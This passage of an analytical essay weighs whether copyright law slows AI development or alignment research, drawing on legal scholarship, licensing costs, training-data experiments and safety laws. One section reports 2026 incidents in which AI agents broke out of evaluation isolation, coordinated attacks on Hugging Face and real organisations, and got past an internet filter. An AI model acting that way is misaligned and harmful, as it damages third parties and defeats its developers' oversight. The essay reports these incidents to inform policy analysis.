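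Casper's most important reply was that a restriction should be judged by how much it slows alignment research compared with dangerous research, so harm to alignment research does not settle the matter by itself. Suppose that dangerous AI is ten years away and safety researchers need twelve years to prepare for it. They will have done about 83% of the work when it arrives. Now suppose that a copyright rule cuts the pace of AI development by a fifth, which postpones dangerous AI by two and a half years. If the rule slows safety research by only a tenth, researchers will have done about 94% of their work in time. If it slows safety research by 30%, they will have done only 73%. If it slows both by a fifth, the figure stays at 83%, but governments will still have gained two and a half years.

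Casper asked for a plausible story in which a copyright law would hold back alignment researchers more than everyone else. Pope's argument comes closest, but it doesn't show that the law would harm alignment more than capabilities. Companies need huge amounts of text to make frontier models capable, so a shortage would hurt both capabilities and alignment work. Langosco thought such a law would clearly slow capabilities, and that any harm to alignment was more speculative and probably weaker.

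Casper also pointed out that some rules would avoid the problem, such as a law requiring companies to make their models "forget" certain works on request. He thought this would burden only the company offering the model to the public.

### Kosoy's thresholds

Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the mathematical theory of alignment, thought that most limits on data and compute might well do more good than harm, but she saw arguments on both sides. She believed that current algorithms lack some ingredients of general intelligence, but that developers might still reach it by brute force if a very large training run produced the missing ingredients on its own. Evolution produced humans in a similar way, without being intelligent itself.

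A system found in this way could have goals of its own. Even if developers trained it to imitate people, it might do so only while that served its goals. Kosoy disagrees here with Pope, who regards imitation as the best starting point for alignment. More human text makes advanced AI safer if Pope is right, but on Kosoy's view it could help developers produce a dangerous system that only appears to share human values.

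Kosoy describes three thresholds for the resources needed to build AI powerful enough to transform the world. Developers who have all the key algorithms and ignore alignment need the least. Building aligned AI takes more. She guesses that brute force with something like today's algorithms takes the most. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the thresholds are 10, 40 and 100 units, and a government limits the resources any developer can use.

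| Limit | What developers could build | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 150 units | Aligned AI, or unaligned AI by either route | Brute force could cause a catastrophe |
| 60 units | Aligned or unaligned AI, with the key algorithms | Kosoy's preferred range, since brute force is impossible |
| 25 units | Only unaligned AI, with the key algorithms | Nobody can build a safe alternative |
| 5 units | No transformative AI | Researchers gain time |

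Even at 60 units, a developer with the key algorithms could ignore alignment and build a dangerous system. The limit only rules out brute force and leaves enough resources for a safe design.

In Kosoy's model, if the government starts with the strictest limit, 5 units, and later raises it gradually, the limit must pass through the range from 10 to 40, where only unaligned AI is possible. People who worry about overhang want to lift restrictions slowly, but in this model a slow release could be more dangerous than a fast one. Licensing might have this effect, because developers would regain access to data one agreement at a time.

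The order of the thresholds is also uncertain. Kosoy thought a good theory of alignment might make AI more efficient as well as safer, and that a system capable enough to transform the world could probably work out what people value. But safeguards could require extra resources, and developers might have to avoid efficient methods that nobody fully understands. If aligned AI needed more resources than brute-force AI, any limit that allowed aligned AI would also allow brute-force AI.

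Each approach can also have separate thresholds for data and compute. Suppose that brute force needs 50 units of data and 100 of compute, while an aligned design needs 60 of data and 20 of compute. Any data limit that stopped brute force would also stop the aligned design, whereas a compute limit of 50 would stop only brute force. With other numbers, a data limit would work better. Copyright can restrict only data, and judges would set the level without considering either threshold. Kosoy's model therefore supports Barnett's demand for careful targeting, although she favoured restrictions more than he did.

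### The five-year exception

Barnett allowed one exception. If very powerful AI was less than five years away, there might be little to do except join vaguely friendly groups and help them pass badly designed rules. He called this "desperate, but sensible". Five years from his post is December 2027. He did not define "very powerful AI", so whether the exception applies depends partly on which milestone one chooses.

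Anthropic's forecast falls within the period. In March 2025 the company told the White House that it expected powerful AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains why its author is sceptical of the forecast.

During 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its median date for the full automation of coding roughly three to five years later because of improvements to its methods, according to its *AI Futures Model* (2025). A change in the calculation thus shifted the forecast by up to the full length of Barnett's exception.

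The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows why such forecasts remain unstable. One of its models takes the factor by which AI speeds up programmers today, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, puts the present speed-up at 2x. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found between 1.04x and 1.2x but suspected that its figures were too low, while an internal Anthropic survey gave an average of 4x. The remainder is 0.2 on METR's higher figure and 3 on Anthropic's, a fifteenfold difference, or nearly four doublings. The remainder's growth rate must also be estimated.

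Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy have longer timelines. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) study of the debate over jobs describes a "patient" group, including the economist Daron Acemoglu, that expects technical limits and cautious employers to hold AI back. This group thinks it will be more than ten years before AI can reliably complete many work tasks. Even the "alarmed" group, which includes the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, expects this to take five to ten years, according to the study. But the first dangerous system could arrive well before AI is reliable at work, so these forecasts do not rule out an earlier catastrophe.

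Barnett's later forecast was also about the economy. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives 2035 to 2040 as his median for when economic growth will exceed 5%. By that measure his exception does not apply, even if the five-year period restarts at the end of 2026.

If powerful AI is very close, as Anthropic forecasts, a new lawsuit as slow as *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* would end too late to delay it. Barnett's exception therefore gives more support to cases already well advanced, or to a law that could take effect quickly, than to new lawsuits.

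### Waiting for a better opportunity

Barnett expected that if powerful AI was further away, people would get other chances to regulate it for the right reasons. He argued that people naturally care about human extinction, and that the danger would become more obvious as AI improved. By November 2023 he thought events were proving him right. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* cites President Biden's executive order on AI, a British summit on AI safety and a statement by leading scientists warning of extinction. Barnett concluded that substantial regulation was likely in any case, and that AI-risk advocates should concentrate on its quality. He gave a 60–90% chance that by 2035 the United States would require sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models.

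His optimism about governments was partly premature, since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. But concern about AI itself has kept growing. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who hopes for "voluntary slowdowns" until developers agree on shared safety standards. *We Should Slow Down* (2026) backs a petition for "pacing the frontier", mainly because its author fears that rapid change will strain an already fragile society. As Barnett predicted, neither uses copyright to argue for slowing down. Such statements may not lead to binding rules.

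Barnett has since moved further from the people he was advising. In a 2024 post in his *Quick takes*, he described himself as more optimistic about AI than most of them and less inclined to support heavy regulation. He later co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that builds virtual work environments for AI. In *You Better Mechanize*, Zvi Mowshowitz strongly disagreed with the founders but thought their decision to start the company followed from their beliefs, including that AGI (AI with general, human-level abilities) is relatively far off. Barnett now also stresses that a pause would delay medical advances that could save people alive today. His 2022 argument does not depend on any of this, so someone much more afraid of AI could still accept it.

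## The case for regulating AI danger directly

Barnett wanted people who fear an AI catastrophe to wait for laws aimed at that danger. Several legal scholars also think copyright is the wrong law for governing AI, though most of them worry more about creators, competition and privacy than about extinction.

Crouch (2024), a law professor, urges caution about treating intellectual property rights, including patents and trade secrets, as a primary tool for regulating AI. *IP Rights and AI Regulation*, a post on his law blog Patently-O that summarises a longer article, argues that these rights influence what companies choose to invent but give regulators few ways to deal with biased algorithms, invasions of privacy or the concentration of power among technology companies. Trade secrecy can even obstruct oversight by letting a company withhold information an inspector would need. The same problem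 affects catastrophic risk, because a regulator can't judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon if the developer keeps its test results secret.

### Craig's copyright trap

In *The AI-Copyright Trap*, published in the Chicago-Kent Law Review's special issue *AI Disrupting Law*, Craig (2025) warns critics of AI against believing that copyright is the best tool for supporting human creators and culture. Carys Craig, a copyright scholar at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto, calls this belief a trap because stronger copyright would satisfy a few powerful companies while harming the vulnerable artists who find it most attractive. She adds that once lawmakers adopted this belief, they would find it practically impossible to escape.

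Craig thinks training doesn't infringe copyright, because a model turns text into statistics and isn't an audience with whom the author communicates. In her view, copyright matters only when an output closely resembles a particular protected work, and existing law already covers that. She wants copyright neither to reward the use of generative AI nor to obstruct its development.

Craig describes three assumptions that lead people into the trap. One is that anything valuable must belong to somebody, so a company that profits from a book without paying must have stolen something. She replies that authors can still use and sell their books after a company trains on them. Copyright also leaves facts, ideas and artistic styles free for everyone to use. She quotes the legal scholar Wendy Gordon, who argued that no culture could exist if it prohibited all free riding.

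Almost every use of a digital work makes a copy in the background, and no human reads the copies that a developer makes for training. Craig would rather ask whether someone has used a work to communicate with an audience than assume, as people tend to, that copying is wrong in itself. This is a minority position in the American cases so far. The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* treated training as copying that needed fair use as a defence.

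The last assumption is that copyright supports struggling artists. Publishers and record labels often own the rights and keep most of the royalties, and Craig points out that creators have grown poorer during decades of expanding copyright. She also doubts that licence fees would amount to much for each person. The first release of the image generator Stable Diffusion needed 2.3 billion images. Dividing $1 billion equally among them would have paid about 43 cents per image. Payments for books can be much larger, as Anthropic's settlement showed, but that money compensates authors and publishers for piracy and doesn't give them a continuing income from training.

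Craig mostly asserts, rather than argues, that lawmakers couldn't escape the trap. She expects the companies that benefit from stronger copyright to defend it, and she describes how quickly assumptions changed in Canada. In 2019 a parliamentary committee recommended an exception that would let people analyse protected works by computer, and very few witnesses objected. The government didn't enact it, and by 2021 the creative industries uniformly opposed such an exception. In a later consultation, the government asked "what level of remuneration would be appropriate" for training, without first asking whether developers should pay anything.

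This shows that a debate can shift towards rights holders within a few years, but not that it can't shift back. The US government has since supported fair use in the OpenAI litigation, despite opposition from publishers. Craig's warning is more persuasive about a new statutory right to payment than about a single court ruling, because the statutory right would create organisations that depend on collecting the money.

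AI-risk advocates should also be careful about treating Craig as an ally. She takes seriously the suspicion that technology leaders who called in 2023 for a pause wanted to feed AI hype, distract the public from present harms and obtain rules protecting their own companies. She is concerned with equality, culture and public access to knowledge, and thinks licensing would leave the best tools to the most powerful companies.

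Her alternatives match each law to a problem. She would use privacy law against invasions of privacy, competition law against corporate power, and labour law to protect creative workers. In *The Copyright Trap and AI Policy*, an interview on the AI lab TL;DR podcast, she supports regulating training data and suggests taxing large technology companies to fund the arts instead of setting up collective licensing. She offers no remedy for catastrophic risk, but by the same reasoning, that risk would need a law about dangerous capabilities.

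### An imperfect law already in force

The practical reply, which Ellen also made, is that copyright law is already in force. Undark's *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights* (2023) argued that AI was changing too quickly for existing regulation and that intellectual property law might help. Craig reports similar views from several scholars. Pamela Samuelson said that copyright was the only existing law that could "bring generative AI systems to their knees". Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun wrote that many artists and activists see it as one of the few remaining ways to hold the technology industry accountable.

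Craig herself recognises that copyright could obstruct AI development. She thinks that getting consent from every author in a large dataset, and crediting each one, is so impractical that people who demand it must want to block generative AI or slow it down. Yet she also says that copyright will not stop the technology from developing further. Both claims can be true if wealthy companies buy a few large archives and do without the rest.

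Judges already consider a technology's public benefits when they assess fair use. Amanda Levendowski, another legal scholar whom Craig discusses, thinks they should weigh its public harms too. This could aim copyright more directly at danger, since a judge could, in principle, count the risk of catastrophe against a developer.

Considering a model's danger in fair use cases would be an awkward way to regulate weapons or rogue AI. A judge would have to assess the model's biological knowledge in a copyright dispute about novels, probably without the evidence that a safety regulator would demand. The author who sued could still settle and withdraw the case. A developer that had bought licences would not need to claim fair use, so the question of danger would not arise.

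In *Polyphonic AI Regulation*, Lim, a law professor at Penn State, proposes keeping copyright as one of several laws that govern AI together. Antitrust law would stop large companies from shutting rivals out of chips, data or models, and copyright would determine when developers may train on protected works. The right of publicity would protect people's own voices and faces from imitation, and privacy law would give people more control over data about their behaviour.

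Lim wants a task force of federal agencies to prevent these laws from interfering with one another. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, has said it might act against a developer even when the developer's training is fair use. Lim worries that this could subject companies to conflicting rules. He also thinks judges can borrow methods from other fields of law. Antitrust courts ask whether a small but significant price rise would make customers switch to another product. A judge in a fair-use case could ask whether customers would switch to the AI's output if the original work's price rose. If they would, the two probably compete, and the case for fair use is weaker.

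None of Lim's four laws covers a model that could escape its developer's control or help someone create a pathogen. He also isn't trying to slow AI, since he considers training transformative and warns that too much regulation could drive researchers and investment abroad. But his proposal suggests that people don't have to choose between copyright and safety law. If four kinds of law can operate side by side, a fifth could address catastrophic risk. Lim's task force could contribute to it, because he imagines the task force developing schemes to certify AI in advance.

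A safety law would need clear limits. *robot regulations*, an article in the South Carolina Law Review, recommends that rules for generative AI focus narrowly on particular probabilities of harm, and warns against letting interested parties decide how a technology develops. Copyright gives rights holders some of that power when they can refuse a licence. But the article's standard is hard to meet for catastrophic risk, because nobody can reliably calculate the probability of an event that has never happened.

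### Copyright exposure and catastrophic hazard

The four hypothetical systems in the table show that copyright liability is a poor guide to how dangerous a system is. Exposure means the risk of a successful copyright claim, and hazard means how much the system could contribute to mass deaths or loss of human control. Full licences cover both training and outputs. The ratings are rough judgements.

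| System | Exposure without licences | Exposure with full licences | Catastrophic hazard, licensed or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music generator trained on commercial recordings | High | Very low | Negligible |
| General chatbot trained on books, news and web pages | High | Very low | Moderate, and higher in more capable models |
| Biology model trained on public genetic sequences | Low | Very low | High if it can help design pathogens |
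| Agent improved mainly by reinforcement learning | Low for the added training, plus any exposure from the model it started with | Very low | High if it can pursue harmful goals unsupervised |

A music generator can seriously harm musicians' incomes, and a Munich court has already held Suno liable, but such a system has no obvious way to cause a catastrophe. A general chatbot is exposed to copyright liability for similar reasons but is much more dangerous, because the abilities that help it write software may also help a criminal attack a power grid.

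The biology model's ratings are the other way round. Copyright protects original expression, whereas genetic sequences are facts about living things, so there may be no rights holder who could sue. Copyright can cover other biological data, though. Craig gives the example of a doctor's photograph of a patient's wound, which copyright protects just as it protects a comic strip. She also cites Scientific American's *We Need Smart Intellectual Property Laws for Artificial Intelligence*, in which James Love warned that rules made for music and art could extend to scientific papers and medical research data. Strict copyright could therefore hold back a system that detects tumours while barely affecting one that designs viruses.

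Liability might even move research in a dangerous direction. Pasquale and Sun suggest that copyright problems could encourage people working on AI-generated music, films and novels to turn to medicine, agriculture or logistics. Craig doubts that those fields would escape copyright. If they did escape it, society might gain better medicines, but some people would move from making songs to research that can also produce weapons.

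A developer training an AI agent can generate many of the practice tasks, such as programming problems, without copying anyone's work. Copyright still affects most agents indirectly, because they start from a language model trained on text. But a developer that already has such a model can make it much more capable without training it on more books.

If all four developers bought full licences, their copyright exposure would almost disappear, but the hazard would stay the same, because paying publishers doesn't change a chatbot's parameters or abilities. A legal exception can have the same effect without any payment. Singapore's 2021 exception for computational analysis, which Scientific American describes, covers machine learning as long as the developer has lawful access to the data, and rights holders can't override it by contract.

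Copyright liability and danger are more connected in practice than these examples suggest. The leading developers train general models on enormous amounts of text, so the two often occur together, and high licence fees could reduce what a company spends on more powerful models. Casper gave roughly this answer to Barnett. But the connection depends on how companies build AI today, and it weakens as they rely more on reinforcement learning or licensed data.

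### Laws aimed at dangerous models

Europe now has a safety law in force that is comparable to copyright law. Supporters of copyright could fairly say that no such law was in force when Undark made its case in 2023. The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains both copyright and safety rules and keeps them separate. Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must have a policy for complying with copyright law. Companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack.

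The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The amount of computation is only a rough measure of danger, and a small but dangerous biology model could fall below the threshold, although the European Commission can designate models on other grounds. Still, a developer can't avoid the Act's safety duties by paying for its training data.

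The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, the same as Anthropic's settlement over pirated books. Copyright infringement can therefore cost a developer as much as breaking Europe's main AI safety law, but copyright law can't force the withdrawal of a dangerous model if the developer has all the licences it needs.

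The Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, even though the developer may already be running a dangerous system internally. Governments can also postpone direct regulation. The National Law Review reported that an amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. Copyright law is harder for governments to delay because rights holders can sue without waiting for a regulator.

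New York has chosen a lighter approach in its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq. The largest frontier developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, but they don't need the state's approval before releasing a model. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic paid 500 times the higher amount in its copyright settlement, so the fines alone are unlikely to deter a large company. Public safety plans may matter more, because investors, employees and courts can compare a company's promises with its conduct.

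The United States still has nothing similar at the national level. President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors on 29 September 2026, but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and has no legal force. Supporters of using copyright to slow AI development can therefore still argue that copyright is the strongest law American courts can apply to frontier developers, even if it is the wrong law for the purpose.

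Another option is to base lawsuits on danger instead of copyright. People injured by an AI system may already be able to sue its developer for negligence. Such lawsuits work less well for the worst disasters, because the damage could exceed what the company can pay, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be nobody left to sue. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless. He would also require developers to carry insurance and let courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

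For example, suppose that releasing a model creates a 10% chance of an accident costing $100 million and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. Under ordinary damages, the company's expected liability for the accident is $10 million. The catastrophe adds an expected loss to society of $1 billion, but the company would go bankrupt long before paying for it. To make the company account for that loss, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened.

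The size of the payment would then reflect the danger, whereas copyright damages reflect the number of works copied. But courts would need believable estimates of very small probabilities. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's actual losses. The award in this example would be a hundred times those losses. Weil's approach also depends on a smaller accident happening first.

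### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused training

Both companies paused some of their training in 2026 because of security and safety incidents. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

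OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It then began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the deployment of its latest models, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. After these incidents, Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

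OpenAI paused training again in September. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

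Copyright would have been a poor substitute for these decisions. The summer pauses mostly affected reinforcement learning, to which copyright barely applies, and the companies acted within weeks, far sooner than a lawsuit could have forced them to. The pauses also focused on the systems and training methods that had caused concern, so other work could continue.

They were voluntary, however, and a company can change its mind. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Public embarrassment and fear of new regulation may also have influenced both companies. Had New York's law been in force in July, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours, but it could still have decided for itself whether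 to carry on training.

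## How much copyright liability slows the largest developers

Copyright liability has so far been mainly an expense for the largest developers. OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted training in 2026 over security, but neither has reported stopping a training run because of copyright. The largest known payment is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz*, and the company's income grew so quickly that the sum was much smaller relative to that income by the time the court approved the settlement.

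### The cost of the Bartz settlement

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement covers more than 482,000 books, according to Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). That is about $3,100 a book before legal fees, which the judge set at just over $101 million.

The table compares the settlement with what a court could have awarded for the same books, rounding their number to 500,000. It also converts each total into days of Anthropic's revenue, which was about $9 billion annualised at the end of 2025 and more than $47 billion in May 2026. Companies usually calculate annualised revenue by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve, and no auditor has checked these figures.

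| Payment per work | Total for 500,000 works | Days of revenue, end of 2025 | Days of revenue, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750, the statutory minimum | $375 million | 15 | 3 |
| $3,000, roughly the settlement | $1.5 billion | 61 | 12 |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $15 billion | 608 | 116 |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $75 billion | 3,042 | 582 |

The settlement therefore cost Anthropic about two months of revenue at the earlier rate, or less than two weeks at the later one. The company spends heavily on computing power, so the payment was a greater burden than these figures suggest. But Anthropic could pay in instalments over about two years, and it raised $13 billion from investors in September 2025, the month it filed the settlement.

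A trial could have been far more expensive. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* put the potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Even at the maximum for wilful infringement, damages of $200 billion would require more than 1.3 million works, far more than the settlement covered. Anthropic had stored more than seven million pirated copies, but some were duplicates, and many books had not been registered in time to qualify for statutory damages.

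Authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement still have open claims, and music publishers are suing Anthropic for $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). The music publishers could get that much only if a court awarded close to the maximum of $150,000 for every song. Even that would equal only about 23 days of Anthropic's revenue at the May 2026 rate.

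The faster a developer's budget grows, the less copyright costs delay it. If a company doubles its spending on computing every year and copyright costs permanently take 10% of that budget, it will reach any given level of spending about eight weeks later than it would have without them. The delay stays at eight weeks however long the payments continue, because the rest of the budget keeps doubling. Copyright costs would have to take half the budget to delay the company by a year. A one-time payment would have less effect than ongoing payments, and investors may replace the money.

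### What licences cost

Developers keep most training licence prices secret, but journalists have reported a few. News Corp's five-year agreement with OpenAI is worth more than $250 million, or about $50 million a year. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay about $60 million a year for Reddit posts. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. A developer that bought all three licences would spend about $135 million a year, roughly one day of Anthropic's revenue in May 2026. The two news agreements also let the buyer display articles to users, so training accounts for only part of the price.

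Licensing books costs more. In 2024 HarperCollins offered its authors a deal under which an AI company would pay $5,000 to use a book for three years, with half going to the author. At that price, 500,000 books would cost $2.5 billion, or about $830 million a year. Anthropic earned that much in about six and a half days in May 2026.

Where courts follow Judge Alsup, a developer can avoid most of this expense by buying and scanning printed books. If each book costs $20 to buy and scan, half a million cost $10 million, which is less than two hours of Anthropic's revenue at the same rate. Paying authors for permission costs hundreds of times more than buying second-hand copies, so the cost of compliance depends heavily on which of these the law requires.

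### Models trained without unlicensed works

Even developers with ample money cannot buy rights from holders who refuse to sell or cannot be found. Researchers have therefore tested how much worse a language model performs when it is trained without works its developers have no permission to use.

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of text that is either out of copyright or licensed for anyone to reuse for any purpose. It includes scientific papers, government documents, old books, software, Wikipedia and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. They excluded sources where someone other than the rights holder might have attached the licence. After they removed duplicates, badly scanned pages and low-quality code, 1.8 terabytes remained.

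They first trained small models that differed only in their data. Each had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 28 billion tokens, the small units into which software divides text. The model trained on the Common Pile averaged 40.8% on seven tests of knowledge and common sense, while the one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages, averaged 43.7%.

The gap varied by test. On exam questions from many subjects, where guessing would score 25%, the openly licensed model scored 29.5% and the FineWeb model 29.1%. On a test of choosing how a description of an everyday situation should sensibly continue, the openly licensed model scored 39.9% and the FineWeb model 48.2%. Kandpal and colleagues point out that performance on this test depends heavily on text such as personal blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies and sport. People rarely publish such text under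 an open licence.

They then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The one trained on one trillion tokens averaged 54.7% on eleven tests, compared with 53.4% for the same-sized version of Meta's first Llama model, which was trained on about as many tokens. The one trained on two trillion tokens averaged 57.4%, compared with 55.8% for Llama 2 and 58.8% for a similar model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

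These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate the quality of openly licensed text. The rival models date from 2023 and early 2024, and training methods had improved by the time Kandpal and colleagues built Comma. For example, they finished training on a selection of their best sources. The experiment with small models is a fairer test of the data, and in it the models trained on openly licensed text were about three percentage points behind.

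A newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, averaged 71.3% on the same eleven tests. It had trained on 36 trillion tokens, however, so its lead is better evidence of the value of having a lot of text than of the value of unlicensed text in itself. The filtered Common Pile contains about 460 billion tokens. To reach one trillion, Kandpal and colleagues repeated many sources six times, and for two trillion they repeated some up to 16 times. A developer would have to train on the whole collection about 78 times to match Qwen3's token count.

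Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a model learns almost as much from text it sees up to four times as from new text, but that further repetition soon stops helping. By that standard, the filtered Common Pile is enough for a training run of about two trillion tokens. A developer could relax the filters or add other languages, and the supply is growing, since about half of the unfiltered collection dates from after 2020. Even so, the total would still be far smaller than Qwen3's training set.

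### Respecting opt-outs

A developer could follow a weaker rule and leave out only the websites that have objected. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues tested this in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), using FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They removed every site whose robots.txt file blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, even if the site had allowed crawling when its pages were copied. This cut the collection by only 8%.

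Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The model trained on data that included opted-out sites averaged 42.5% on ten tests, and the one trained without those sites averaged 42.8%. They then also removed data from 1,158 news publishers, to simulate every newspaper opting out, and the average was 42.6%.

The differences between these averages are mostly noise. The model that respected opt-outs leads only because of its score on one test, which involves working out what a pronoun refers to. Without that test, the model that ignored opt-outs would lead by 41.4% to 41.1%. Neither result suggests that respecting opt-outs greatly reduces general knowledge in models of this size.

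Opt-outs reduced model performance more in medicine, where large publishers and health websites often block crawlers. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without blocked sites and continued its training for another 100 billion tokens. When they added blocked medical pages at this stage, the score rose from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions about biomedical research and from 44.5% to 46.9% on a set of public-health and science claims. In a shorter experiment, the extra medical text did not improve answers about biomedical research, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

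News mattered less than one might expect, partly because other websites republish it. Fan and colleagues found New York Times passages even in the collection that respected the newspaper's opt-out. Blocking crawlers may therefore not keep a publisher's articles out of a model, which makes opt-outs less effective at protecting creators and at slowing AI.

Apertus is the largest of these tests. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in September 2025. The developers respected opt-outs retroactively, as Fan and colleagues had done, and still had enough text to train on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly the same amount Meta had used for Llama 3.1 a year earlier.

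The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* website describes the models as competitive with the best open models of the same size. But Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that although people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, weaknesses on important tasks made it less competitive. Those weaknesses may have little to do with copyright, because a public project also has less computing power and fewer engineers than OpenAI or Google. The Swiss team added step-by-step reasoning and image processing in version 1.5, in July 2026, long after the leading companies did.

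### Applying the results to frontier models

All of these models are much smaller than the ones that worry AI-risk advocates. Training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate operations | Text left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues' model | 1.5 billion | 100 billion | 9 × 10^20 | Sites that had opted out |
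| Comma, larger run | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10^22 | Everything without an open licence, unless out of copyright |
| Apertus, larger version | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | Sites that had opted out |

Apertus's training compute was just below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. Comma used about 1/120 of that threshold, and the model in the opt-out study used about 1/11,000. The evidence about opt-outs therefore extends fairly close to the scale of frontier models from a few years ago, but the evidence about using only openly licensed text comes from much smaller models.

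Missing data could matter more in larger models. Fan and colleagues warn that small models may lack the capacity to absorb much of their training data. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on New York Times articles. Their model trained with data from blocked sites answered 28.9% correctly, and the one trained without it answered 27.5%. Guessing would give 25%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o answered 89.8% correctly. Because both small models scored close to chance, their results can't show how much a large model would lose if it were trained without the newspaper's articles.

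The largest companies have options that these researchers lacked. They can buy licences, pay experts to write new material and train on their customers' conversations where the terms of service allow it. They can also generate text with models they already have. About 40% of the pretraining data for Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model released in December 2024, was synthetic (written by other models). Phi-4 beat GPT-4o, which had produced much of that text, on some tests of science and mathematics.

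Synthetic text doesn't fully remove the legal problem, because the model that generates it has usually been trained on unlicensed works. Kandpal and colleagues excluded text from such models from the Common Pile because it is unsettled whether anyone can give it an open licence. A developer whose original training counts as fair use faces little legal risk from using synthetic text. But if a court finds the original training unlawful, rights holders could argue that everything built on it is unlawful too.

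Reinforcement learning further reduces the need for text. In January 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, without showing it examples of how to reason. This training raised its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. But R1-Zero began as a language model trained on nearly 15 trillion tokens. It is unclear whether reinforcement learning could replace the text that a new developer needs for this initial training.

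Losing access to unlicensed text would therefore probably hurt frontier developers most if they had to train their models again from scratch. If they could keep their existing models, as Anthropic did, they could use those models to write practice material and continue with reinforcement learning. A restriction only on future copying would slow them much less.

### Postponed and withdrawn models

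No frontier developer has publicly said that it postponed, retrained or withdrew a language model because of copyright. This doesn't rule out small delays, since a company has little reason to announce that its lawyers held up a dataset. A long delay to a leading model would be harder to hide. Anthropic kept releasing new versions of Claude throughout the *Bartz* litigation, which lasted almost two years from the first complaint to final approval.

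*Kadrey v. Meta* shows how a developer can avoid a delay over copyright. Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licences for books, according to Judge Chhabria's ruling. It found the negotiations difficult, partly because authors, rather than publishers, often held the right to license books for training. Meta then gave up on licensing and downloaded the books from a shadow library. Waiting for permission might have slowed Llama, but Meta took the legal risk and won the main part of the case.

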